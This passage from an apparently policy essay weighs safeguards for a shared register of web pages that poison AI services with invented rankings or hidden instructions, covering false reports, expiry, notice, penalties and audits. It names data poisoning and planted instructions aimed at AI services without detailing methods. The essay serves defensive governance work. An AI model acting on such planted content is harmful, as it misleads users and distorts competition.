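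Members of the register could abuse it too. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association whose fire safety code many governments adopted. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipe, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court held that the steel makers could not escape antitrust liability by arguing that they were only trying to influence those governments. A register that listed sites by a simple vote would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

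The terrorist content database has already led to an accusation of this kind. In 2022 adult performers sued Meta and companies behind the subscription site OnlyFans, alleging that somebody had bribed Meta employees to put performers who used competing sites on a terrorism blacklist. The companies denied it, and the allegation is not known to have been proved. But the performers could not look up whether they were on the list, and outsiders could not easily disprove the allegation.

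A false report may be illegal. A lawyer quoted in 聯合新聞網's *廣告變AI引用內容 陸官媒批GEO軟體投餵假資料* says that using technical means to suppress information about a competitor may violate China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. He was discussing GEO software, but his argument would also apply to framing a competitor. The victim would still have to prove who was behind the campaign, and the difficulty of proving this also protects poisoners.

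### Which safeguards would help

A register needs a rule on what evidence justifies an entry. Chen and Zhu distinguish false advertising from disruption of an AI service, which a report can easily confuse. An invented ranking can be false advertising even if no AI service ever cites it, so the evidence needs to show that the ranking was invented. Proving that somebody disrupted an AI service requires evidence of the technical methods and their effect, and one bad answer is not enough. Chen and Zhu would combine repeated tests at different times with records of unusual citations and of where the articles appeared. They also say that frequent publication or an AI recommendation does not prove wrongdoing on its own.

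This suggests that a register entry should include evidence that a specific claim is false, or a saved copy of the hidden instructions. Test results would show how urgent the warning is. In the wristband example, the 50 articles would be listed, but the victim's website would not be if its own claims were true. Listing the false pages instead of the company they praise removes most of the reward for framing somebody. However, the register would miss some real campaigns, including the sets of one-sided but individually truthful articles that Chen and Zhu find hardest to judge.

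Expiry limits how long a mistake lasts. Suppose the register holds the 900 poisoned and 500 honest pages that remained after human review, and each entry lapses after 90 days unless a different reviewer confirms it. If the new reviewer is equally accurate and does not repeat the first one's mistakes, about 855 poisoned pages and 25 honest ones stay on the list. The second review covers 1,400 pages, compared with 10,940 in the first, so it takes much less work. It also wrongly clears about 45 poisoned pages, but members could reduce that risk by monitoring lapsed pages for a while. For medical claims, a register might reasonably keep an entry in force until the second review is finished.

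Expiry would also help publishers who never find out that they are listed. Publishers can't appeal a listing they don't know about, and many small sites don't check whether AI services cite them, so the register would have to notify them. Because the notice would also alert guilty publishers, the register could delay it for a few days while members look for the rest of the campaign. A delay of months would make the appeal too late to matter. Someone other than the company that made the report should decide the appeal, and the publisher's competitors should take no part.

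A penalty for false reports would discourage some abuse. China's E-Commerce Law makes a person who maliciously files a false intellectual property complaint liable for double the seller's losses. A register cannot impose damages by itself, but it could require members to accept a similar penalty by contract. It could also record how often each member's reports are wrong. The penalty should apply only to deliberately false reports, because companies already have too little reason to share information, and fining them for honest mistakes would discourage them further.

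Demotion harms an honest publisher less than removal, but it is harder to notice. A manufacturer may investigate if its site disappears completely, but may blame its marketing if the site drops from second to ninth place. An agreement by ten companies to demote the same site can still restrict competition. Demotion is most useful as a temporary measure while somebody checks the evidence.

Outside audits would address the main complaint about the terrorist content database. An auditor could check the evidence for 300 randomly chosen entries. If 10 percent were wrong, the estimate would normally be within about 3.4 percentage points of the true rate, close enough to tell a tolerable register from a bad one. But a random sample could easily miss a few malicious entries, so the auditor should also check every entry that affects a member's competitor. Chen and Zhu suggest gradually introducing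 audits of algorithms in high-risk areas. Such an auditor could check whether each AI service makes its own decision about a listed page, which a competition authority would also want to know.
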